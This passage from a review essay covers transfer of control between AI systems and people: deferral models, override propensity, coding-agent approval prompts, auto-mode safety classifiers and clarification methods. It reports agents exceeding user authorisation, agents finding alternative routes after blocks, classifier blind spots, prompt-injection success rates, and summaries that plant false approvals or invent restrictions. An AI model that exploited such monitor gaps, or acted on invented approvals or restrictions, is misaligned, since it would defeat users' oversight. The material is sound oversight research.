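|---|---|---|
| State | Situation, and the last level of autonomy | Situation, and who was last in control |
| Choice at each step | An action and a level of autonomy | Who acts next |
| Costs | The task, the level of autonomy, the person's effort | The task, each driver's time in control, switching |
| What the system learns | How the person responds at each level | How each driver acts, and how the road changes |
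| Main result | Convergence to the cheapest permitted level | Excess cost over the best switching policy grows more slowly than the number of steps |
| Test | Simulated delivery robot and overtaking car | Simulated driving on a three-lane road |
| If the person is slow to respond | Not modelled | Not modelled |

The guarantee in the right-hand column concerns regret, which is how much worse the system does in total than if it had known the best switching policy from the start. The bound on regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. With several teams of drivers, the method can pool what it learns about the road while learning about each driver separately. On the simulated road, it did much better than a standard algorithm without pooling when there were ten teams, and about equally well when there was one.

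On the simulated road, the penalty was 10 for hitting another car, 4 for stones and 2 for grass. The machine had trained only on a road that began without traffic, and the simulated person judged the cells ahead with some random error. The system learned to let the machine drive on quiet roads and to hand over to the person when traffic got heavier.

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues use a machine that can already drive alone. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) instead trains the machine together with the rule that determines who acts, starting from records of people working on their own. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), the AI narrows the available actions to a smaller set and the person picks one, so control never switches. This could help someone who is present but fallible, though they must act at every step.

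### More cases than people

A system that always defers to the best expert will send every deferred case to one person if that person is better than everyone else. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for fraud analysts at a bank. A fixed penalty for each deferral reduces the load, but the right penalty changes whenever someone is on holiday. Their method lets the bank set how many cases each analyst can take when it uses the system, so nobody has to retrain the models when the rota changes.

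Their system estimates how likely the software and each analyst are to be right about each case, then assigns the whole batch together to minimise the total cost of errors within the limits. Suppose there are two alerts and two analysts, who can each handle one. Ana would be right about the first alert 95% of the time and the second 90%, while Ben would be right 90% and 60% of the time. If Ana gets the first alert because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving Ben the first alert and Ana the second raises that number to 1.8.

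The estimates need only one analyst's past decision per case, which is closer to what a bank would have on file than every analyst's opinion on every case. Alves and colleagues also train the software on all cases, because it may have to decide some itself if analysts are away. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. That is a useful reduction, but the method limits how many cases each analyst receives, which does little to account for when they are available. An analyst with room for 20 more cases may still be at lunch when an urgent one arrives.

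Scerri and colleagues addressed the same shortage differently in their 2004 work on uncrewed aircraft. Their system represents each coordination task as a role, so that an agent can reason about which roles would benefit from human input. A mobile agent then carries the decision around the group, following a planned strategy, until it either gets an answer from someone or decides by itself. The plan therefore covers both delay and the choice of person, whereas Alves and colleagues handle only the choice of person. But the 2004 system does not learn which person is good at which decision.

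### Allowing for an override

In the cases so far, the system chooses when to involve a person. A supervisor may also step in without being asked, and a robot that expects this can sometimes leave it to the supervisor to take over. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a person and a robot who share a goal, with only one in control at a time. At each step, either can act to change who is in control.

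Control passes from the person to the robot only when both agree. When the robot has control, it always passes to the person if both agree. If the person tries to take over without an offer from the robot, the attempt succeeds with probability p, which Banik and Hovakimyan call the person's override propensity.

Let Δ be the future cost that the team would save by having the person in control, h the cost of his attempt to take over, and a the cost of the robot's offer. When the robot has control, the expected net savings are:

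- pΔ − h if the person overrides on his own
- Δ − h − a if they agree on a handover
- 0 if neither acts

The offer carries a penalty of a and raises the chance of a transfer from p to 1. Take the paper's values of h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, and suppose Δ is 0.6. If p is 0.7, an override saves 0.12 and an agreed handover saves 0.10, so the robot should make no offer and let the person step in. If p is 0.3, an override loses 0.12 while a handover still saves 0.10, so the robot should offer the person control.

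An override by the person alone can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 here. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the supervisor, or making it easier for him to take over, when his propensity p is below this threshold. The advice is sensible, but human control can still be a good idea when p is low, as long as the robot takes part in the handover.

The weakest part of the proposal is how the robot estimates p from experience. The estimate is the share of occasions when the person overrode a robot that was in control and had not offered to hand over. Those occasions include the ones when the robot was doing fine. If a supervisor rightly leaves a competent robot alone for 100 flights, the estimate is zero, and the robot will act as if an attentive supervisor were absent. A better estimate would count only the occasions when an override was needed, but the robot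 may not be able to recognise them.

In the test, a simulated drone descends to a target height. The policy's average cost was 40.5, which is 6% lower than when the simulated person always had control (43.2) and 11% lower than when the autopilot did (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which its results do not support. A simple rule that called in the person whenever the drone was far from its target had the highest average cost, 55.3, because it ignored both the cost of switching and the chance that the person would respond.

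The policy has another inconsistency. The paper describes the person as overriding alone from early in the descent, but p is 0.3 for the first nine steps, so the threshold of 0.6 should rule this out. The descent lasts only three seconds, with an average of 1.8 changes of control. The "person" is a second autopilot with more aggressive settings, and the policy knows p in advance. The test shows that the calculation can save something when its assumptions hold, but it provides no evidence about human supervisors.

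### How far the two lines converged

Both lines of work arrived at a Markov decision process whose state includes who is in control, with separate costs for the task and for human involvement. If a competence-aware system has only two levels of autonomy, manual and unsupervised, and its cost of autonomy depends on the previous level, it is very nearly the switching model of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues. The main difference is that the competence-aware system also plans the machine's actions, whereas the switching model takes the machine's behaviour as given. Wray and colleagues had included the controller in the state four years earlier, and Friday's planner had done so in 2002.

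The multi-agent and machine-learning models differ on what happens between the request and the handover. The multi-agent models include failed transfers, messages to a distracted driver and actions that the agent can interrupt, but mostly rely on the designer to describe the person. The machine-learning models learn how good the expert is, sometimes with guarantees about how quickly they learn it, but assume that the expert takes over instantly. Basich and colleagues, who belong to the multi-agent line, also leave out the handover because they consider it a separate problem. They still have to allow for it by hand, by forbidding their simulated car to ask for approval when it is in the oncoming lane, where it can't safely stop and wait for an answer.

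The omission could matter a good deal. On the three-lane road, traffic gets heavier at random and without warning. If the person needed three steps to take over, a policy that calls him when traffic builds up would leave the machine to drive the first three rows of heavy traffic, where it is least reliable. The system could plan for this delay if its state included "asked but not yet answered", as the state in Friday's planner already did. This requires a larger model and data on how quickly people respond, which records of finished decisions often don't contain. Mirsky and colleagues also list human availability among the things that models of control transfer will have to represent for today's agents.

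Few studies in either line of work involve real people. The simulated drivers, fraud analysts and drone pilot perform as well just after taking over as they do later. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that people often change how they act when control switches. A driver who has just looked up from his phone probably drives worse for the first few seconds than one who has been watching the road, and in an emergency he may have only those seconds to act.

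## Approval prompts in language-model agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running commands on a computer. Before certain actions, it stops and shows the developer an approval prompt. In the earlier models of transfer of control, the person may be slow or absent, but a developer supervising a coding agent is often at the keyboard when a prompt appears. The developer can answer at once, and may do so without reading it.

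### From a command to a decision

When the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposes a command such as "npm test", which runs a project's tests, the program around the model first compares the command with rules set by the user or their organisation. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the command run. According to Anthropic, the program checks the rules in that order and stops at the first match, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. If a company denies every command for a cloud service, a developer can't allow a harmless one that only lists files.

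Written instructions to the model can change what it tries to do, but the program enforces these rules regardless.

If no rule matches "npm test", the user sees a short description, the command itself and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to automatic review; or no. The second answer creates an allow rule for all later sessions in the same project, so one click can settle hundreds of future decisions. The program offers this answer only when the prompt can show everything the rule would permit. The user can attach a comment. If the user refuses with a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and keeps working, but if there is no comment, the agent stops.

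How often he sees such a prompt depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, describes six.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, and commands that only read | Approves most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Also edits and common file operations in the project folder | Reviews edits afterwards, approves other commands |
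| Plan | Reading and exploring | Approves or changes a plan before the agent edits anything |
| Auto | Whatever a second model, the classifier, lets through | Answers prompts from ask rules and after repeated blocks |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or has it already | Sets the rules beforehand |
| Bypass | Nearly everything that no deny rule covers | Watches, and interrupts if necessary |

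When an action needs approval in Manual mode, the task waits for the user to answer. If no user is present, Manual mode denies the action unless a rule or another program has approved it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a developer could not start a large task and walk away under the original default, which required approval for every file write and shell command.

### The user as approver

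*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role and illustrates each with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request.
2. **Collaborator.** Both work on the task, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
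3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for his preferences and expert knowledge.
4. **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it needs a password or his consent to a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The user can read a log and switch the agent off.

At level 3 the agent might ask the user to clarify what the final report should look like. At level 4 it picks a format and shows the user an approval prompt.

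Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Claude Code is evidence for this, since the same model can work at several levels. Plan mode resembles level 3, and bypass mode comes close to level 5. Manual mode resembles level 4 in that the user approves or refuses actions, but it asks about routine edits as well as consequential actions. Auto mode is closer to level 4 as they describe it.

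They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. Testers would first run the agent without a user, then increase the user's involvement until the agent succeeded often enough. A certificate for Claude Code would have to cover its least restrictive mode, because users can change modes during a session. The test measures how much help an agent needs to finish a task, so it gives little evidence of whether requiring the user's approval would stop a harmful action.

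Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests. If approvers accept every request, the only practical difference between a level-4 agent and a level-5 agent is that the level-4 agent sometimes pauses for approval.

### Approval rates and catch rates

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate and took this as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

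Reviewers may well approve commands without checking them, but a high approval rate is not enough to establish this. Suppose 3 of every 100 proposed commands are harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those three approves 97%, and so does one who refuses three at random, although the second reviewer has only a 3% chance of catching any given harmful command. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%.

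The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could be due to the model proposing fewer bad commands or to a change in the mix of prompts, so it does not show that people became less careful. The rate also covers only the prompts that people still saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

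Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. This difference is suggestive, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to improve it, because the refusal option, "No, keep planning", lets the user say what to change.

The catch rate, the share of harmful commands that a reviewer stops, is a better measure of attention. To measure it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment rather than on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

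The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers stopped. Therefore, the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
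| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed, so they tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. This makes an inattentive person a poor second check.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who approve without reading also get through more prompts. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the late group may have contained more of these testers.

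With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, but the rate for working developers could be well above or below that figure. Developers protecting their own company's database have more reason to read the prompts than paid testers in an artificial project. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made them catch more. The rate for working developers would have to be several times higher than 13.6% to match the classifier.

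Anthropic was also measuring its own product, using commands and a comparison it had chosen, and it published the results in the post that announced the product as the new default. The post gives no figure from this experiment for how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. This matters because a reviewer who refuses every command has a catch rate of 100%.

People who do pay attention may still follow the agent's lead. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. They chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, and that option had been randomly assigned. If each decision had two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. Agreeing was not an error, since the choices were between reasonable methods, but the experts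 were supposed to be making the decisions.

### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic responded by letting a classifier, a second language model, make the routine decisions. In auto mode, the program applies the user's rules first, but it suspends allow rules broad enough to let almost any code run. Read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and access to outside services.

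The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. It also does not receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because these may contain prompt injections, which are instructions an outsider has planted to redirect the agent. Without this information, the classifier sometimes cannot tell where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job the agent wants to cancel.

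It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic reported these error rates in March:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
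| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 52 overreaching actions came from real sessions at Anthropic in which the agent went beyond what its user had authorised. With so few cases, the classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also can't be used to compare the classifier with people, because some came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action.

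In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but does not authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

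Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks are mistakes when harmful actions are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, the classifier stops about 8 of them and wrongly blocks 40 others. To make these mistakes less disruptive, Anthropic sends the reason for a block back to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue without involving the user.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. If the user then approves the blocked action, auto mode resumes. Three independent false alarms in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three actions, so consecutive blocks almost certainly have a common cause. The agent may be pursuing something it shouldn't, or the classifier may lack the information that a server belongs to the user's own company. A person can tell these apart quite easily, so this is a good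 time to ask. When nobody was present, the March version ended the run at this point. The current version leaves the blocked action undone and lets the agent continue.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people chose their own mode and may have used Manual mode for riskier work. It also doesn't measure how often sessions of each kind were flagged.

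The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. Some of the attacks were hidden from Anthropic, so the improvement probably does not come only from tuning to known examples.

The evidence supports auto mode for people who approve prompts without reading them or have turned the prompts off. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command, and in August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

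### Cursor and Codex

Cursor, a code editor with its own agents, takes a similar approach. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small model that reviews any action not already covered by an allow list or a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach). They told the model to be more lenient when the stakes are low and more cautious when they are high. As in Claude Code, the agent receives an explanation when an action is blocked, and it often finds another way.

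Cursor's and Anthropic's classifiers differ mainly in what they may read. Cursor's can open project files before it decides, so it can judge a command that runs a script by the script's contents. Anthropic's relies on the session record, which protects it better from hostile text but can leave it without the relevant facts.

Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak compare this with some business customers who previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The 4% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because it includes correct blocks and covers only the actions that reach the classifier. Gomes and McPeak built a test set of 6,122 labelled actions from their own developers' sessions, added synthetic dangerous cases, and ran cases repeatedly to find ones where the verdict kept changing.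 They do not publish a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, so although the system rarely interrupts people, readers cannot tell how many dangerous actions it misses.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a permission mode called Auto-review and a less restricted one called Full Access. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review, a rate about 70% lower. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

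With all permission checks off, the same Claude models let through only 0.09% of attacks on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to catch. The test therefore provides very little evidence about the benefit of Anthropic's classifier, although Anthropic presents the result as a win for auto mode. It provides good evidence about how the underlying models resist such attacks, and some evidence about the benefit of OpenAI's reviewer. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared.

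### How supervision changes with experience

People can supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting, without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models in other developers' products. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to 9% of work steps.

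Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions in advance and interrupt the agent more while it is working. The increase in interruptions suggests that they are not becoming more careless. But part of that increase may occur because users who have switched off the prompts can no longer stop a bad command by refusing it, so they have to interrupt the agent instead.

The rise in automatic approval may also have causes other than growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval of every edit and command by default at the time, and some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. People who dislike supervising an agent may also have stopped using Claude Code long before their 750th session.

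Claude Code stopped to ask users something more often than they interrupted it, according to The Decoder. These stops can include questions about what the user meant, which need a different kind of answer from a permission prompt. An interruption rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because it doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

### Permissions that pass through a summary

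A user can also state a limit in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything until he has reviewed it. Anthropic's classifier treats this as a reason to block an action, even one the standard rules would allow. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation at every check. A language model can take in only a certain amount of text, so during long tasks the agent replaces most of the earlier history with a summary of its work, a step known as compaction, and the limit can be lost with the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

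A summary can also add permissions and restrictions that never existed. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested small open models on synthetic office and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger that recorded which actions were allowed, were forbidden or needed approval. Partway through, the model had to summarise its work, and a fresh copy of the model continued from the summary alone.

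Two AI readers checked the suspicious summaries against the ledger. On new tasks, they confirmed an unfounded restriction in 1.2% of the summaries from one model and 2.4% from the other. Unfounded approvals were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. In one case, a colleague had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval.

Chu tested whether the unfounded sentences mattered by restoring each task to the moment of the summary and rerunning the successor with neutral filler in their place.

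| Unfounded sentence | What the successor did | With the sentence | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction, planned test | Asked for confirmation | 126 of 148 runs | 119 of 148 |
| Restriction, follow-up | Asked for confirmation | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 |
| Approval, two sets combined | Acted without permission | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Approval, later set | Acted without permission | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

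The planned test found no significant effect of invented restrictions, and the effect in the follow-up disappears when certain task types are excluded. The result for approvals is more worrying because the successor did something nobody had permitted. But Chu combined those two sets only after seeing the data, and the drop in the later set was not significant.

When Chu planted a false approval in the summary, successors took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the correct permissions alongside the false approval reduced this to 42 runs, while replacing the false approval with filler reduced it to 1. A system that only reminds an agent of its permissions may therefore fail to correct a mistake already in the agent's notes.

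A small change to the instructions prevented most of the invented restrictions. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one saying that approval is needed only where the rules or the user's request require it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while requests for necessary approvals hardly changed. Every requirement in this setting was written down. In an office where some are not, the new sentence could discourage the agent from asking questions it should ask.

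The models had at most 21 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading commercial models have. The successor never saw the user's original request, which may have made it rely more on the summary. The AI readers were two copies of the same model, and their labels agreed with Chu's on 78% of the 60 summaries Chu labelled by hand. The rates could be quite different in a commercial product, but either way it is sensible to keep permissions in a record that the program enforces and the model can't rewrite.

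### User-set rules and the price of a prompt

Allow, ask and deny rules are much like the constraints that Electric Elves users could set in 2000, and in both systems a prohibition overrides everything else. But Friday, the Electric Elves agent, also avoided steps that might lead to a forbidden one, whereas a permission rule applies only to the current command. A coding agent may delete an old configuration file, which its rules allow, and then be blocked by a deny rule from installing the new one. Friday could look ahead because its developers had listed every state a meeting could be in, which nobody can do for a software project.

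Friday's model also put a number on each interruption. The coding agents described here limit interruptions in other ways, through modes, lists and fixed thresholds such as three blocks in a row. These choices still imply a price. Adding the second stage to Anthropic's classifier reduces wrong blocks by 8.1 percentage points and increases missed overreaching actions by 10.4. If b is the share of actions that are harmful, K the loss from a wrong block and L the loss from a harmful action that gets through, the second stage is worthwhile when:

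(1 − b) · 0.081 · K > b · 0.104 · L

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second stage's decision should be final only when L, the damage from a missed harmful action, is less than about 780 times K, the loss from a wrong block. If a wrong block wastes half a minute, the limit is six and a half hours of damage. That seems reasonable for a broken test environment but far too low for a deleted customer database. The calculation is rough because the miss rates come from 52 cases, but it would still show a designer that the second stage's decision should not be final for every kind of action.

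Friday's model did not allow for people's answers getting worse as they are asked more questions. Suppose again that one command in 1,000 is harmful, that each harmful command takes 1,000 minutes to repair, and that dealing with a prompt takes 15 seconds, or 0.25 minutes. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful commands saves an average of 0.9 minutes per prompt, well above the time the prompt takes. At the testers' early catch rate of 17%, the saving is 0.17 minutes, and at their rate after 50 prompts it is 0.05 minutes, both less than the time the prompt takes. If fatigue causes the decline, every unnecessary prompt also makes the person less likely to stop the next harmful command, an effect that neither the simple rule nor the 2002 planner includes.

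## Clarification requests in language-model agents

When a system defers, the expert's answer is the decision, whereas an agent that asks for clarification keeps the task and can still misuse the answer. For clarification requests, Q_H in the simple rule Q_H − C > Q_A therefore becomes the expected quality of the agent's own decision once it has the answer.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is the amount by which an answer is expected to improve the agent's decision. If d is a possible decision, U(d) its utility and z the answer, then:

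VOI = E_z[ max_d E[U(d) | z] ] − max_d E[U(d)]

The first term is the expected utility if the agent hears the answer and then picks the best decision. The second is the expected utility of the best decision without asking. The agent should ask when the difference exceeds the utility lost by asking.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that is building a daily sales report and doesn't know which time zone defines a business day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent assigns a 70% probability to New York time and 30% to London time, and that a wrong guess takes 60 minutes to fix. Guessing New York has an expected loss of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes. The table compares three questions the agent could ask.

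| Question | What the agent learns | Expected loss after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which time zone do you want? | The right answer | 0 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Are most customers on the East Coast? | Yes (50% likely) makes New York 85% likely; no makes it 55% | 18 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Does the finance team work in New York? | Yes (60% likely) makes New York 90% likely; no makes it 40% | 13.2 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

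The second question is worthless because New York remains the better guess whatever the answer, even though the agent is quite unsure of that answer and would learn something from it. The third question has some value because a "no" would make the agent switch to London. If a question takes three minutes, the agent should ask the first, could reasonably ask the third if nobody knew the answer to the first, and should never ask the second.

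A coding agent can write several programs and compare their behaviour to test roughly whether the answer to a clarifying question would matter. According to *CONTRA* (2026), the ClarifyGPT method samples programs from the same requirement, runs them on the same inputs and generates questions from the differences in their behaviour. *CONTRA* also looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does. If all the programs behave alike, the ambiguity probably doesn't matter, though the model may have made the same wrong assumption every time.

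### KnowNo and conformal prediction

These calculations need probabilities, and a language model's confidence is often inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that lets a robot use inaccurate confidence and still meet a target success rate. In one example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five.

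KnowNo then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. The developers first collect N example scenarios and label the correct step in each. For every example they subtract the model's score for the correct step from 1, and they sort the results from smallest to largest. If ε is the failure rate they will accept, they take the number at position:

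⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. This number is q̂. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, the position is 341. Suppose the 341st number is 0.8. KnowNo then keeps options that score at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot asks which one to use. With scores of 0.85 and 0.10, it uses the plastic bowl without asking.

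The method works because a new scenario from the same source as the examples is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. The correct step therefore reaches the threshold at least 85% of the time, however poor the scores are. Poor scores leave more options in the set, so the robot asks more often. In an office kitchen test, the robot asked for help in 67% of scenarios with Google's model PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, and chose the right step 87% of the time with both. Without help, PaLM-2L chose correctly 62% of the time.

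For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score a whole sequence by its lowest-scoring step, so the guarantee covers the complete task. They also tighten the threshold slightly so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the example sets they could have drawn.

The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, that the text describing the scene is accurate, and that the robot can carry out its chosen action. The last assumption failed in the kitchen, where the robot completed only 76% of the tasks against a target of 85%. Like the guarantee for selective classifiers, this guarantee also holds only on average, not for each kind of instruction.

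KnowNo assigns no penalty to asking a question. The designer chooses a target failure rate, and the robot asks as often as needed to meet it. The basic rule also ignores the consequences of a mistake. If two options remain, the robot asks, whether choosing the wrong one would start a fire or put a snack on the wrong side of the table. KnowNo is therefore closer to Geifman and El-Yaniv's method of setting a target error rate for a classifier than to a value-of-information calculation.

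Later work has tried to find out why a planner is uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists methods that separate ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks, check plans against explicit assumptions, and combine uncertainty about single steps with uncertainty about a whole run. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a separate model to trigger requests for help and compares it with conformal methods on familiar scenes and on scenes with unseen or moved objects, where the conformal guarantee no longer formally holds. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) still presents KnowNo as a way to limit the risk of failure when nobody can independently verify each action.

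### Several agents and one busy person

KnowNo assumes one robot and a person who answers immediately. Wang and colleagues study several agents that share one person, who is often busy. Each agent has its own task, which lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a manager will accept. Part of the task doesn't depend on that information.

In each period, an agent can search its records for the answer or do one unit of the independent work. It can also send the person a question, and then carry on searching or working while the question waits. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability h and answers at most one question. If a search finds the answer first, the agent withdraws its question. The model has four costs:

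- w for each period in which a task is unfinished
- c for each search
- κ for each question sent, because it interrupts the person
- η for each answer, because it takes up the person's time

A failed search makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and that each search then finds it half the time. The first search succeeds with a probability of 30%, the second with 21% if the first failed, and the fifth with only 4%. An agent that has asked its question and has no other work left should search again while the person is away if:

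q · (η + w/h) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds. A successful search spares the person from answering and saves an average wait of 1/h periods. With w = η = 1, h = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should search five times and then wait.

Independent work can make it better to ask sooner, even though an agent with other things to do seems to need help less. The table gives expected costs for w = κ = η = 1, c = 0.1 and h = 0.5, when one search is enough to tell whether the records contain the answer and there is a 50% chance that they do.

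| Independent work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent asks first and the person is available, the agent can do its remaining work while the person answers. Searching first would take time away from that work. With one unit left, the best policy is therefore to ask at once, which raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A designer who judges agents by how rarely they ask would pick the worse policy here.

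Working while waiting has much the same effect as a coordination change in the 2002 model, such as postponing a meeting. A postponement lets Friday wait without holding up the attendees, and an agent with three periods of independent work left can wait three periods without delaying the task. Unlike a postponement, this work inconveniences nobody, but the agent can't create more of it when it runs out, whereas Friday could postpone the meeting again.

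### Which question to answer first

When several questions are pending, the best one to answer depends on all of them. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the person is always available and one search shows whether the records contain an answer.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total loss of 6.10, compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first (7.36 compared with 7.65), because task A's own search will probably succeed in the meantime and leave time for C. A and B are identical in the two cases, so no score computed from each task separately can produce both choices.

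An exact solution quickly becomes too large to compute, so Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates V_i, the lowest expected cost of each task with a person to itself, and V_ij, the lowest expected cost of each pair of tasks that share a person. The difference is the price of sharing him:

Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j

If two tasks have no independent work left, no search can help, and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average. If each period of delay adds a loss of 1, the extra loss is 2. The policy estimates the future loss from any situation by adding the V_i for all tasks and the Δ_ij for all pairs of tasks. In each period, it chooses the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future loss.

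This policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. If no remaining search can succeed, it is within a factor of two of the optimum. Wang and colleagues compared it with four others on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks.

| Policy | How it works | Average cost above the optimum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination | Includes the price of sharing the person | 0.07% | 1.87% |
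| Singleton | Plans for each task as if it had its own person | 1.24% | 21.0% |
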